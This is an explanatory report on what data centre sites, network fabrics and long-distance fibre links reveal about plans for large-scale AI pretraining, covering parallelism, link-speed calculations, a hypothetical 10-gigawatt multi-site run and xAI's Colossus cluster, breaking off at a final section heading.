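# What Data Centre Sites and the Links Between Them Reveal About Plans for Large-Scale AI Pretraining

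## Why pretraining needs tightly linked chips and other uses mostly do not

Companies train and run large AI models in data centres that hold tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). The chips do three main kinds of work. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest single training job, in which a model learns to predict a very large body of data. In reinforcement learning (RL), which comes later, the model attempts tasks and software adjusts it based on the scores of those attempts, which are called rollouts. Inference is running the finished model to produce output.

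The same chips can handle pretraining and other uses, but the amount of data they must exchange differs enormously. In ordinary pretraining, every chip on the job has to combine its results with those of all the others every few seconds, while two chips answering different users need not communicate at all. AI companies seldom publish their training plans, but buildings, power contracts and fibre routes are hard to keep secret, so outside observers try to use them to infer the plans.

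A company that puts 100,000 chips on one network, or lays a very fast link between two distant campuses, may be planning to run large pretraining jobs. Whether an outsider can infer this from the layout depends on what each kind of work requires of a network and on what other reasons a company might have to build the same thing.

### One step of pretraining

A model consists of parameters (also called weights), the numbers that training adjusts. The largest models now have trillions of them. Pretraining proceeds in steps, and every group of chips starts each step with the same parameters. The software takes a batch of text, already cut into word fragments called tokens, and divides it among the groups. Each group runs its share forward through the model's layers, compares the model's predictions with the actual text, and then works backward through the layers to compute how each parameter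 should change to reduce the error. The resulting list of corrections, called the gradient, contains one number for every parameter, so it is about as large as the model. The groups add their gradients together, and each applies the same combined correction before the next step begins.

GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, used about 3.2 million tokens per batch, or some 26 copies of Dante's *Divine Comedy*, according to *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on the network traffic of training. A developer cannot avoid the exchange by making batches even larger, because past a certain point, the critical batch size, more data in a batch hardly improves the correction. The total amount of data therefore largely fixes the number of steps, and adding chips makes each step shorter and the exchanges more frequent.

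Training of this kind is synchronous, so all chips must combine their results before any starts the next step. The slowest chip or link therefore limits the speed of the whole job, and a single failure can halt it. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues at Meta, 2026) reports a failure every 18 minutes at that scale. Restarting the whole job took up to 10 of those minutes, which left 44% of the time for useful training. The paper's method raised that share to 80% by letting the healthy copies of the model continue while the damaged one restarts. The healthy copies still exchange gradients at every step.

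### Three ways to divide the work

A large model does not fit on one chip. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 100 billion parameters needs 200 gigabytes. Avesani and colleagues estimate that training takes four to ten times as much memory as the model itself, because the chips must also store gradients, intermediate results and the optimizer's state. Developers therefore split the work across chips in several ways at once, each of which produces its own traffic between them.

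Tensor parallelism splits the arithmetic inside each layer across a group of chips, which must combine their partial results before they can use them. They do this with an all-reduce, which sums the data from all members of the group and returns the total to each. Tensor parallelism typically takes four all-reduces per layer, two in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. The tutorial works through a very small model of 12 layers and about 128 million parameters on eight GPUs. Each all-reduce handles about 50 megabytes, and one occurs every 1.5 milliseconds in the forward pass and every 3 milliseconds in the backward pass. A signal needs about 5 microseconds to cross a kilometre of fibre, so a round trip between buildings 100 kilometres apart would add a millisecond of delay, on top of the time needed to transmit the data. Tensor parallelism therefore normally stays inside a server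 or a rack.

Pipeline parallelism assigns whole layers to different chips. A 96-layer model might be split into eight stages of 12 layers, one per GPU. Each stage passes its output, called activations, to the next stage, and corrections travel back along the same path. Only neighbouring stages communicate, once per portion of the batch instead of several times per layer. Delay still matters because a stage sits idle when it has no input. Developers usually keep the pipeline within one cluster, on its fabric (the dedicated network that joins the AI chips).

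In data parallelism, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch. The copies exchange data only near the end of each step, when they sum their gradients. In the small example, this means one exchange of 256 megabytes per step, compared with 96 exchanges under tensor parallelism. The exchange grows with the model and is huge for large models, but it is infrequent and can tolerate some delay, so it is the part that can run between sites.

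Builders lay out their networks accordingly. *100,000 H100 Clusters* (Patel and Nishball, 2024) described the usual scheme at the time as tensor parallelism within a server of eight GPUs, pipeline parallelism within an "island" of well-connected servers, and data parallelism between islands. Meta followed the same order for its Llama 3 models. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), tensor parallelism usually stayed within one server, and data parallelism was outermost because it tolerates the longest delays. Racks have since grown, and one current Nvidia design links 72 GPUs closely enough for tensor parallelism.

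A cluster of more than 100,000 GPUs often needs several buildings, as Salpekar and colleagues at Meta explain in *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025). In Meta's network, the delay between two GPUs is 7 times as long across racks as within a rack, 15 times as long across zones of a building, and 30 times as long across buildings. The engineers therefore keep each copy of the model, which occupies thousands of GPUs, inside one zone or building, and send only the gradient exchange between buildings.

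A training pipeline is usually kept within one data centre, but it does not have to be. *GeoPipe* (2025) describes a way to run one across data centres by rearranging the schedule so that the extra delay leaves fewer chips idle. It shares the usual view that tensor parallelism is unsuitable for use across sites.

### How fast a link the gradient exchange needs

For example, if a model of 1 trillion parameters is trained across two sites that each hold at least one full copy, and gradients take up 2 bytes per parameter, each site must send the other 2 terabytes, or 16 terabits, at every step. This example assumes that the computing part of a step takes 5 seconds.

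| Speed of the link | Time for the exchange | Share of time spent computing, if exchange and computing do not overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 petabit per second | 16 milliseconds | 99.7% |
| 10 terabits per second | 1.6 seconds | 76% |
| 10 gigabits per second | about 27 minutes | 0.3% |

The bottom row is a good business internet connection, which rules out ordinary synchronous pretraining. The middle row is tolerable but expensive, because a quarter of the time on very costly chips is wasted.

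The table depends on several assumptions, including the number of sites. The common ring method of all-reduce passes pieces of the gradient around a circle of participants. With *p* participants and a gradient of size *M*, each sends 2 × (*p* − 1)/*p* × *M*, which is exactly *M* for two sites and approaches 2*M* as the number of sites grows. The table also assumes that computing stops during the exchange. In practice, the gradients of the last layers are ready first, and chips can send them while still working on the earlier layers. Salpekar and colleagues overlap computing and communication in this way, so a 10-terabit link may delay training much less than the table suggests.

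The length of the step matters just as much. *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, by the research group Epoch AI, plans a hypothetical 10-gigawatt run with steps of close to five seconds. Meta's steps on about 100,000 GPUs averaged about 20 seconds. Epoch AI wanted the exchange to add no more than 5% to computing time. For the trillion-parameter model, that requires 64 terabits per second with 5-second steps, or 16 with 20-second steps. The sites therefore need a link of tens of terabits per second, give or take a factor of a few, which requires dedicated fibre. Training methods that exchange gradients less often, or in compressed form, would need less capacity.

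### Reinforcement learning

Unlike pretraining, RL can be split between one set of machines that runs the current model to generate rollouts and another, the trainer, that computes gradients from the scored rollouts and updates the parameters. The rollout machines exchange no gradients. They send rollouts to the trainer and receive new weights from time to time. Ruan, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *AuroraRL* that the rollouts are very small compared with the model.

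Rollout machines can often run with less precise numbers, at 1 byte per parameter, so a full set of weights for the trillion-parameter model is 8 terabits. If the trainer sends out a full set every ten minutes, the traffic averages about 13 gigabits per second. The gradient exchange of pretraining, spread evenly over each 5-second step, averages 3.2 terabits per second, or 240 times as much.

Ten minutes is also a short interval between weight updates for a model of this size. *NeMo-DCR* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a run of Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in which the rollout phase took 12,202 seconds, or 87% of a step. New weights were therefore due about every four hours, which brings the average data rate below 0.6 gigabits per second.

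Averages somewhat understate the need for fast links. If the rollout machines must wait for new weights before they start again, the transfer itself has to be quick. In the same work, a full set of weights for a trillion-parameter model took 87.5 minutes to travel between two regions of Amazon's cloud over ordinary connections. But RL changes parameters by tiny amounts, and the commonly used 16-bit format rounds most of these changes away, so only 1–2% of the stored values differ from one step to the next. By sending only the differences, Jiang and colleagues cut the transfer to between 150 and 300 seconds, even when they assumed a larger share of changed values than they had measured. This method does not carry over to pretraining. Ruan and colleagues note that the learning rate, which scales each correction, is about a hundred times higher there, and the updates are not sparse in the same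 way.

Their own system kept its trainer on a well-connected cluster and placed the rollout machines in up to four regions of the world, over links of 1 to 10 gigabits per second. Its speed came within 9% of a setup in a single data centre. The models had only 4 to 14 billion parameters, so this result alone would prove little about the largest ones. But the coding company Cursor trained Composer 2, which has 1.04 trillion parameters, on GPUs in three regions, with rollouts running in both the United States and Europe. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the changes at each step compressed to a few gigabytes, and the rollout clusters fetched them from ordinary cloud storage with no direct connection to the trainer. Five gigabytes every ten minutes would average less than 70 megabits per second, which a household connection can manage.

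Two parts of RL still need closely linked chips: the trainer and the rollout machines. The trainer runs essentially the same step as pretraining, in which it processes a batch, computes gradients, sums them and updates the model, and it has to split a large model over many chips in the same ways. Cursor's trainer used data parallelism, and also spread long texts over several chips and placed different sub-networks of the model on different chips. The rollout machines, like those used for inference, need a tightly linked group of chips for each copy of a very large model, but the copies don't need tight links to each other. Rollouts take more than 70% of the time in the kind of RL that Jiang and colleagues study, so a company that spent most of its computing on RL could spread a good part of it across separate sites.

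### Inference

Serving a model to users is the easiest use to spread across sites, because close links matter only between chips running the same copy of the model. Requests are independent of one another, and so are copies, so an operator who needs more capacity can add copies in the same building or on another continent.

One copy of a large model can fit on a few chips. *FlashBoot* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports loading DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model with 1.6 trillion parameters, onto a single server with four GPUs, one eighteenth of a 72-GPU rack. The weights take up 217 gigabytes on each GPU. At the same density, Kimi-K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would need about seven GPUs for its weights. Operators use more than this minimum because conversations in progress also take up memory and because spreading a model over more chips can serve more users at once. Even so, the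 natural unit is a rack or a few racks, and *FlashBoot* describes the rack as the emerging unit for deploying large models across the industry. A cluster of 100,000 chips on one fabric is more than a thousand times the size of one rack, and inference gives operators no obvious reason to pay for it.

Inference can also use high-capacity links between sites, which complicates the picture. It has two phases: the model first reads the prompt (prefill) and then generates the answer (decode). Many operators run the phases on different machines, so the prefill machines must send the decode machines the working memory for each request. With one older model, 512 GPUs reading prompts of 32,000 tokens would send out 3.8 terabits per second, which in practice confines both phases to one data centre. Newer models keep a much smaller working memory. *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), from Moonshot AI and Tsinghua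 University, calculates that with such a model a site of 10,000 GPUs would need only about 1.8 terabits per second to send its results to another data centre. In its case study, splitting the phases between sites raised output by about 15% at equal cost.

So a fast link between two sites can serve inference as well. Scaled up proportionally, 100,000 GPUs doing only prefill would send out about 18 terabits per second, roughly what the trillion-parameter pretraining job needs with 20-second steps. A link of a few terabits per second could therefore be for either training or inference, but one of several hundred terabits per second is much harder to explain without training.

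### When a feature counts as evidence

A feature of a site is a signal of large-scale pretraining if builders are more likely to include it when they plan such a job than when they don't. Cooling systems suit pretraining but don't signal it, because every data centre has them. The test for each feature is whether the builder would have left it out under other plans.

By Bayes' rule, seeing a feature of a site multiplies the odds that its builder plans large pretraining by a ratio, which is the probability of the feature if the builder has such a plan divided by its probability if the builder has any other plan. Observers tend to forget the second probability, but it can greatly change the result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an observer starts at even odds and that 90% of builders with pretraining plans would put a site's chips on one fabric. If 60% of other builders would do the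 same, the ratio is 1.5 and the observer's confidence rises from 50% to 60%. If only 5% of them would, the ratio is 18 and confidence rises to about 95%.

That second probability is high for mere size in one place, because the advantages of building on a single site don't depend on what the chips will compute. Power is the scarcest input, and a company that has secured a large supply has strong reason to use all of it. In 2024 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was converting an old factory in Memphis into a data centre, which Patel and Nishball attribute to a lack of other options for power. A single campus also needs only one land purchase, one set of permits under one set of rules, and one staff of technicians for all its buildings. Building there is faster too, because crews that have finished one hall can start on the next.

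The same pressures can force a builder to split a site it would have preferred to keep whole. Epoch AI reports that requests to connect loads above 200 megawatts to the American grid take more than 55 months to process, and that utilities hesitate to sign very large contracts with customers who might go bankrupt. It expects companies to prefer single large campuses and to divide a training job only when they cannot get enough power in one place. If that is right, having several medium-sized sites is weak evidence that a company is not planning pretraining, at least where fast links join the sites.

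A site's network is more informative than its buildings, because inference could do without the network's expensive parts. Optical transceivers, which convert electrical signals into light, cost more the further they reach. According to Patel and Nishball, those that reach from 500 metres to 2 kilometres can cost 2.5 times as much as those that reach 50 metres, and those that reach further cost more than ten times as much. Builders save money by giving the upper layers of the network less bandwidth than the lower ones. An earlier Meta design for up to 32,000 GPUs had one seventh of the full bandwidth between its islands. The newer one for 100,000 GPUs has a little over a third, both between zones and between buildings. This ratio is more informative than the fact that a site has "one fabric".

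Yet a company that does not know what it will be training in three years may pay for an expensive network so that it can move its capacity between pretraining, RL and inference. Any training method that works across many sites will also work on one campus, as Epoch AI observes, but a method that needs heavy communication will work only on the campus. The extra cost can be small relative to the whole project. In Epoch AI's hypothetical training run, the network between sites added less than 1% to the cost of construction. A network is weaker evidence of a plan to pretrain when it makes up a smaller share of the project's cost.

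Observers also tend to conflate three claims that need different evidence. The weakest is that a site *can* run a large synchronous job. Bandwidth, delay and the number of chips can establish this, but only for a given model size and step length. The industry uses "coherent cluster" for chips on one fabric that can work on a single synchronous job, but the term has no agreed technical threshold and cannot replace those measurements.

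Saying that the builder *intended* such a job is a stronger claim. It can be judged by the test above and by what the builder said at the time, though those statements may have been meant for investors or rivals.

The final claim, that someone actually carried out a large pretraining run, requires a technical report, a statement from the developer or some trace of the site in operation, such as its pattern of power use. A floor plan is not enough. Proof of a run shows that the cluster was capable of it, but not that the company intended it when it ordered the chips, since it may have found that use later. The absence of a run doesn't rule out a plan either, because years can pass between the first power contract and the opening of the last building.

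## How far apart training sites can be

A trillion-parameter model needs a link of tens of terabits per second for its gradient exchange, but that requirement doesn't determine how long the link can be. Each kilometre of fibre adds 5 microseconds of delay and has to be either laid in a new trench or leased from a company that has already laid it. Epoch AI published a worked design for a very large synchronous run spread over the eastern United States, in an attempt to refute the usual industry view that large pretraining runs belong on one campus. Nobody has built the network, but the design's assumptions are public, so readers can check each step and change any assumptions they doubt.

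### A 10-gigawatt run on paper

Ten gigawatts is more than the largest American power plant can produce, and few places could supply that much to a single customer. But many gas plants run only when demand peaks, which leaves them with spare capacity. The one with the most to spare, in Maryland, has about 800 megawatts available and generates 2% of what it could in a year. Epoch AI picks 23 such plants between Illinois, the Philadelphia area and Georgia, each with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare, imagines a data centre near each, and connects the sites in a ring of 4,800 kilometres of fibre. The plants' owners may well have other plans for this capacity, but the example shows that enough power exists when it is drawn from many sites.

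Ten gigawatts would run about 51,000 racks of 72 GPUs, or 3.7 million GPUs. At 30% of their theoretical speed, they could perform 5 × 10²⁸ operations in 100 days, about 100 times the computation used to train Grok 4, which Epoch AI considered the largest training run to date. The hypothetical model has 72 trillion parameters, with 4 trillion active per token, and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens. A real developer would use much of this computing for synthetic data and reinforcement learning rollouts, which are easier to spread across sites, so the design assumes pure pretraining as the worst case.

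Training on 2,000 trillion tokens in batches of 1.1 billion takes about 1.8 million steps. To finish in 100 days, each step can last 4.8 seconds. Epoch AI rounds this to 5 seconds and allows 5% of it, or 250 milliseconds, for the exchange between sites. Even if computing stopped during every exchange, the run would take 105 days instead of 100.

The sites sum their gradients with an all-reduce that uses the ring in both directions. The software cuts the gradient into 23 pieces. For each piece, partial sums travel along the ring from both sides until they meet at one site, which completes the total and sends it back out the same way. The trip in and back out covers about one length of the ring, which takes 24 milliseconds at 5 microseconds per kilometre. Switching equipment adds about 28 microseconds per site, or less than a millisecond in total for 23 sites. Each link carries roughly one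 full gradient in each direction. The gradient consists of 72 trillion 16-bit numbers, or 1.15 petabits, which takes 190 milliseconds to send at 6 petabits per second. The whole exchange therefore takes about 220 milliseconds.

A link of six petabits per second would have 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable. The chips could still fill it, because even the smallest site has about 1,530 racks with 28.8 terabits per second of network ports each. That totals 44 petabits per second, which two such links and the site's internal traffic would share.

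Light's travel time is the smaller part of the 220 milliseconds. Halving every distance would save 12 milliseconds, while doubling the capacity of the links would save 95. On these assumptions, a builder who wants to train across half a continent is limited far more by link capacity, which money can buy, than by distance.

### The batch size behind the five seconds

The five-second step depends on the batch size, which is the least certain number in the design. The software uses each batch to estimate the best correction to the model. When the batch is small, the estimate is noisy, and doubling the batch roughly halves the number of training steps needed. Once the estimate is good, extra tokens add little new information, so a larger batch barely reduces the number of steps.

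Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, measured this at the chip company Cerebras. They trained small models with many batch sizes, worked out how many tokens each batch size needed to reach the same level of error, and fitted a curve to the results. If *B* is the batch size, *D* the tokens needed and *S* the steps needed, the curve amounts to

*D* = *D*min × (1 + *B*/*B*crit)

*S* = *S*min × (1 + *B*crit/*B*)

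Here *D*min is the fewest tokens that can reach the target, *S*min is the fewest steps, and *B*crit is the critical batch size. A run at the critical batch size needs twice the minimum number of tokens and twice the minimum number of steps. Larger batches need many more tokens and save few steps. Bergsma and colleagues found that the critical batch size grows roughly with the square root of the amount of data and does not depend on model size.

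Epoch AI got its 1.1 billion by extending this rule to 2,000 trillion tokens. That is about 20,000 times as many as Bergsma and colleagues used when they checked their formulas at larger scale with a 3.3-billion-parameter model, which was trained on about 100 billion tokens.

*How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (Schaipp, 2026) compares several such formulas and shows how much their predictions can vary. The formulas are for the optimal batch size, which gives the lowest error for a fixed amount of data and is smaller than the critical size. When Schaipp fitted a simple formula directly to one large set of runs, the optimal size grew with the data to the power 0.584. Without the runs that used the most data, the power was 0.468. At 2,000 trillion tokens, the first version gives a batch of about 400 million tokens and the second about 90 million. The formulas also disagree with one another. The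 table below applies two of them, and the largest batch that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model, to the same 100-day run over the same ring.

| Batch size in tokens | Where it comes from | Length of a step | 5% of the step | Link speed needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9 billion | DeepSeek's formula, as Schaipp restates it | 12.5 seconds | 626 milliseconds | 1.9 petabits per second |
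| 1.1 billion | Epoch AI | 4.8 seconds | 238 milliseconds | 5.4 petabits per second |
| 305 million | Schaipp's own formula | 1.3 seconds | 66 milliseconds | 27 petabits per second |
| 63 million | DeepSeek-V3 | 0.27 seconds | 14 milliseconds | no speed is enough |

The last row is a somewhat unfair comparison, because DeepSeek-V3 had far less data and all of these formulas would give it a smaller batch. But it shows where distance sets a limit. Once 5% of a step is shorter than the 24 milliseconds light takes to make the trip, extra fibre cannot help, and the builder must shorten the ring, accept a larger loss or overlap the exchange with computing. For this ring, that happens below about 110 million tokens per batch, a tenth of the figure in the design.

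The 5% also excludes the extra computing that large batches require. By the definition above, a run at the critical batch size uses twice the minimum number of tokens, so roughly half of the computing in the design goes toward finishing sooner. With batches a quarter as large, the same result would need only 1.25 times the minimum. A single campus with a fast fabric could reduce the batch size more easily than 23 sites could, but not by much, because even a batch of 1.1 billion tokens leaves only 300 tokens for each of 3.7 million GPUs.

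### Lost data, broken links and permits

Long links lose some data, which must be resent. Epoch AI counts only losses from random bit errors, and finds that resending about one packet per exchange would add about a millisecond. Congestion is a greater danger, because all the chips send data at the same moment. In *I've Got 99 Problems But FLOPS Ain't One*, Gherghescu, Bădoiu and colleagues (2024) planned a run of similar size on two sites, one on each coast of the United States, with about 800,000 GPUs each. They concluded that computing could completely hide the 30-millisecond delay between the coasts if the link offered at least 20 gigabits per second per GPU (16 petabits per second in all) and lost no data. If the last packets of an exchange had to be resent, the extra 60 milliseconds could leave the chips waiting, especially with sparse models such as Epoch AI's, which activate only some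 of their parameters for each token. These models do less computing per step to hide the delay, but must still exchange gradients for all their parameters. Gherghescu and colleagues therefore called for new transport protocols for long links.

*GeoPipe* was more sceptical and dismissed dedicated full-speed networks between data centres as impractical. The usual protocol for moving data between the memories of different machines also works well only if no packets are lost, so *GeoPipe* used optical equipment to prevent losses on a 120-kilometre link carrying 3.2 terabits per second. That is about a two-thousandth of the speed that the 10-gigawatt run would need.

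Links can also fail. If each of 23 links were down 0.1% of the time, at least one would be down 2.3% of the time, or more than two days in a 100-day run. Training need not stop for all of that time. A ring with one broken link still connects every site, and with the fault-tolerant method of Salpekar and colleagues, the other sites could keep training even if one dropped out.

Epoch AI concedes that permits for a ring through many states would be complex to arrange. Builders could avoid some of the digging by using existing fibre. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a paper on AI governance, notes that the United States already has large amounts of unused "dark" fibre in the ground. However, the design requires 120 fibre pairs, and that many may not be free along the whole ring.

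For these reasons, Epoch AI expects builders to spread a training run across sites only when they can't get enough power at one. It foresees single sites of up to about a gigawatt, and clusters above 10 gigawatts made up of networked sites ranging from hundreds of megawatts to a few gigawatts each. This forecast is uncertain, because the developer Crusoe says its Wyoming campus, planned at 1.8 gigawatts, could grow to 10.

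### What the network would cost

Burying the cable costs about $53,000 per kilometre. The fibre and its casing add only $6,700 per kilometre, even though the cable holds some 120 fibre pairs. Buying and burying the cable for the whole ring costs $290 million. Each site also needs about 240 switches at roughly $20,000 each, which adds $120 million across all the sites. The total of $410 million is less than half a percent of the $90 billion that Epoch AI estimates for building the data centres. The racks would cost another $150 billion.

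The estimate leaves out the optical transceivers, which are a large expense. At 800 gigabits per channel, each link has 7,500 channels with a transceiver at both ends, so the ring needs 345,000 of them. Gherghescu and colleagues put the price of a 400-gigabit transceiver for use inside a data centre at about $1,000. If the faster long-distance kind costs ten times as much, which is a plausible guess, the transceivers would cost about $3.5 billion.

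The estimate may also understate the cost of amplifiers, which long routes need every 60 to 100 kilometres, according to *Multi-Datacenter Training* (Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros, 2024). Epoch AI allows $500 to $1,000 per kilometre for them, or less than $5 million in total. That is so little for 120 fibre pairs that it looks like the price for a single pair. If so, amplifiers for all 120 would cost $290 to $580 million.

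With these corrections, the network costs $4 billion to $4.5 billion, which is 4 to 5% of the cost of construction and less than 2% of the cost of construction and racks together. So "under 1% of construction" is probably wrong, but the network is still a minor expense.

### Tests over real distances

The best-known experiment is Nvidia's, from 2025. *Turbocharge LLM Training Across Long-Haul Data Center Networks* describes training Nvidia's 340-billion-parameter Nemotron-4 model on 3,072 GPUs, half in Chicago and half about 1,000 kilometres away in Ashburn, Virginia. The software first summed gradients within each data centre, so that only the combined result had to cross the long link, and sent that result in small chunks while the GPUs kept computing. The GPUs reached 49% of their theoretical speed, compared with 51% when the same model was trained on the same number of GPUs in Chicago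 alone. Nvidia advertises this as "96% scaling efficiency", which means that splitting a fixed number of GPUs between the two cities reduced training speed by 4%.

A signal took 21 milliseconds to go from one site to the other and back. At 5 microseconds per kilometre it should have taken 10 milliseconds, so the route was probably much longer than the distance between the cities, or equipment along the way added delay. If the delays in Epoch AI's ring were also twice as long as planned, its exchange would take about 240 milliseconds, still just within the limit.

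*Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap* (Papavasileiou, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2026), a study by the glass and fibre manufacturer Corning, reports a much worse result. It simulated the training of GPT-3 on 8,192 GPUs in two data centres. With the data centres 1,000 kilometres apart, training on Nvidia's H100 chips took about 26 times as long as at 0.3 kilometres, and the paper recommends distances of 10 to 100 kilometres. The simulation exchanges gradients separately for every layer. GPT-3 has 96 layers, and if each waited 10 milliseconds for a round trip before the next could start, a step would take about a second longer. That would greatly slow a run with very short steps, but would add 20% to a five-second step. The simulation is therefore a poor guide to what careful software can do, though it is a good warning against careless software. The paper also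 found that distance slows the training of larger models less.

A signal takes 43 milliseconds to cross the United States and return. Training that waits for one such round trip in each five-second step loses less than 1% of its time, though Patel and colleagues thought in 2024 that the delay would be hard to overcome in ordinary synchronous training.

Later evidence comes from larger jobs run over shorter distances. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Harvard and Meta, reports that Meta has run synchronous jobs on 100,000 GPUs across several buildings since it pretrained Llama 4. Traffic between buildings made up 11.3% of the total, and 99% of those packets arrived within 85 microseconds. Light in fibre covers at most 17 kilometres in that time, so the buildings were close together. Meta wants to extend these jobs to regions that may be more than 200 kilometres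 apart, and has built a test network of H100 clusters with spools of up to 500 kilometres of fibre to imitate the distance.

Those experiments show how much the software matters. In tests and simulations, the best arrangement was up to 65% faster than the one Meta had been using. The best arrangement also depends on the model. For a model without sparsity, Li and colleagues would run only the gradient exchange between buildings, as Meta already did. For a sparse model with many sub-networks, the gradients grow so large that it can be better to put different layers in different buildings. A company that buys the fibre therefore still has months of engineering to do, and the best design may change with its next model.

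Meta has demonstrated training across sites at this size and Nvidia at this distance, but neither has done both at once. Google's Gemini training and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 run also used several data centres, but according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, the distances between them are not publicly known. Gizmodo (2025) reports that the director of a state-backed network in China said computing centres pooled across about 2,000 kilometres reach 98% of the efficiency of a single centre. This figure is hard to compare with Nvidia's. The network's most notable result, according to Tom's Hardware, was a transfer of 72 terabytes over 1,000 kilometres. The 10-gigawatt run would have to move twice that amount over every link every five seconds.

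### Cross-site clusters for ordinary customers

Companies far smaller than Google or Meta can now buy such links. Nvidia announced a product line for them, Spectrum-XGS, in August 2025, and insideHPC's *The AI Superfactory* (2025) named the cloud company CoreWeave as one of the first customers. In Nvidia's test over 10 kilometres, Spectrum-XGS completed an all-reduce up to 1.9 times as fast as ordinary Ethernet equipment. Part of the sales pitch is that owners can move capacity more easily between different kinds of work.

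In October 2026 the cloud provider WhiteFiber began selling access to a cluster that spans two data centres 83 kilometres apart. *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the link between them carries 136 terabits per second over 12 strands of leased dark fibre, with a round-trip delay of 0.9 milliseconds. That is fast enough for large-scale pretraining, since the gradient of a trillion-parameter model would cross in 0.12 seconds, or 2.4% of a five-second training step.

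The evidence that the two sites perform as one is weaker. Haim, who works in marketing for the network's supplier, DriveNets, says in *Inside WhiteFiber's long-distance scale-across deployment* that several kinds of training ran at close to single-site speed. According to DriveNets (2026), the validation compared racks at one site with a pair of racks, one at each site. This test provides little evidence of how thousands of racks would behave when all of them send data at once.

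The intended customers include banks, hospitals and governments, few of which will ever pretrain a trillion-parameter model. These customers want a cluster that keeps working when one building fails, and some must keep certain data within one jurisdiction. WhiteFiber (2026) lists inference, telecommunications and edge computing among the uses, along with training.

### Reading separate sites and the links between them

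Building several sites hundreds of kilometres apart is only weak evidence that a company doesn't plan to pretrain a model across them. Delay is the only disadvantage of distance that money can't remove, and it is small compared with training steps that last several seconds. The lack of a fast link between the sites would be much stronger evidence, but only against synchronous training, because some newer methods tolerate slow links.

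The presence of a fast link is harder to interpret, because a company may buy it in case it later wants to pretrain across sites. Suppose that being able to do so across all its sites would be worth $5 billion (an invented figure) to a company that turned out to want it. At Epoch AI's price of $410 million, the network is worth buying if the chance of wanting it is above 8%, so a company would build it even if it considered such a run unlikely. With transceivers included, the price is about $3.9 billion and the chance has to be almost 80%.

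So it matters which part of the link an observer has seen. Trenches and permits make up most of the cost of fibre. Patel and colleagues estimate that laying 1,000 pairs between two cities costs only slightly more than laying 200, so anyone who digs a trench has reason to bury far more fibre than current plans require. Owners also commonly switch on a few wavelengths at first and add more as demand grows. A thick cable therefore shows little more than that its owner wants the option to expand, whereas a company that has paid for hundreds of thousands of transceivers probably expects to use them soon.

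The link's capacity also has to match the number of chips at each end. WhiteFiber's link could carry the gradients of a trillion-parameter model, but a customer who rents a few racks at each site lacks the computing power to train one.

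## Colossus in Memphis: built for training, later rented to rivals

xAI was unusually explicit about the purpose of Colossus, the data centre it opened in Memphis in 2024. It called the site a training cluster from the start and trained two generations of its Grok models there. In May 2026, less than two years after the opening, xAI's new parent company, SpaceX, rented the entire site to Anthropic, a direct competitor. Colossus can therefore show what observers could infer from the site's layout in 2024 and how long those inferences stayed true.

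### One fabric for 100,000 chips

Elon Musk announced in July 2024 that training had started in Memphis on 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, all on "a single RDMA fabric". He announced the complete cluster only in early September, so the July number probably described the design more than the hardware already running. According to the prospectus for SpaceX's share offering, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the shell of an existing factory helped bring the first cluster online in 122 days, compared with about two years for a typical new 100-megawatt data centre. xAI says doubling the cluster to 200,000 chips took another 92 days.

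Remote direct memory access (RDMA) lets a network card write arriving data straight into the receiving machine's memory, including that of its GPUs. On an ordinary network, the server's processor handles the data and copies it, sometimes more than once, before a program can use it. Avoiding those copies saves time when 100,000 chips all send gradients at once. Each GPU at Colossus has its own 400-gigabit network card, so together the first 100,000 could send 40 petabits per second.

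"Single" means that every chip can reach every other over this network, which becomes more expensive to build as chips are added. Each Nvidia switch at Colossus can serve 128 ports at 400 gigabits per second. If half of a switch's ports connect to chips and half to the next layer of switches, two layers can connect about 8,200 chips at full speed (128²/2), and three layers can connect about 524,000 (128³/4). Colossus has too many chips for two layers, so it needed a third, with many more switches and the more expensive optics that reach across a large building. Nvidia reported in October 2024 that the three-layer network sustained 95% of the theoretical data rate, compared with 60% for standard Ethernet.

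Serving Grok to users would have required none of this, because one copy of a large model fits in a rack or a few racks. xAI could have put the same chips in the same factory as a dozen or more separate clusters, without paying for the top layer. A builder with other plans would probably have left the fabric out, so in 2024 it was good evidence of a plan to pretrain.

It was weaker evidence of how well the cluster could do so, because neither "single fabric" nor "coherent", the word SpaceX uses in its prospectus, implies a particular speed.

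### Which models xAI trained there

xAI trained Grok 2, released in August 2024, on fewer chips elsewhere. It trained Grok 3 at Colossus and presented it in February 2025, saying it had used about ten times as much compute as for Grok 2. In July 2025 Musk wrote that 230,000 GPUs at the site were training Grok, while outside cloud companies handled inference. At that point, the site's use matched its design and xAI's stated purpose for it.

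Grok 4, released the same month, complicates this. xAI's announcement said the company had used the 200,000-GPU cluster for reinforcement learning (RL) at the scale of pretraining, and a chart at the launch showed RL and pretraining using roughly equal amounts of computing. If rollouts took more than 70% of the RL time, as in the systems that Jiang and colleagues studied, about a third of the computing used to train Grok 4 went into work that did not need a single network fabric.

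An observer who inferred from the fabric that xAI planned to use it for pretraining would thus have been right about the plan, but only half right about Grok 4. xAI designed the network in the first half of 2024, before OpenAI released o1, the first well-known model to rely on large-scale RL for reasoning, so it could hardly have had Grok 4's mix of pretraining and RL in mind. The network's use changed because training methods changed, and the same chips could do both kinds of work.

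### Colossus 2 and the third campus

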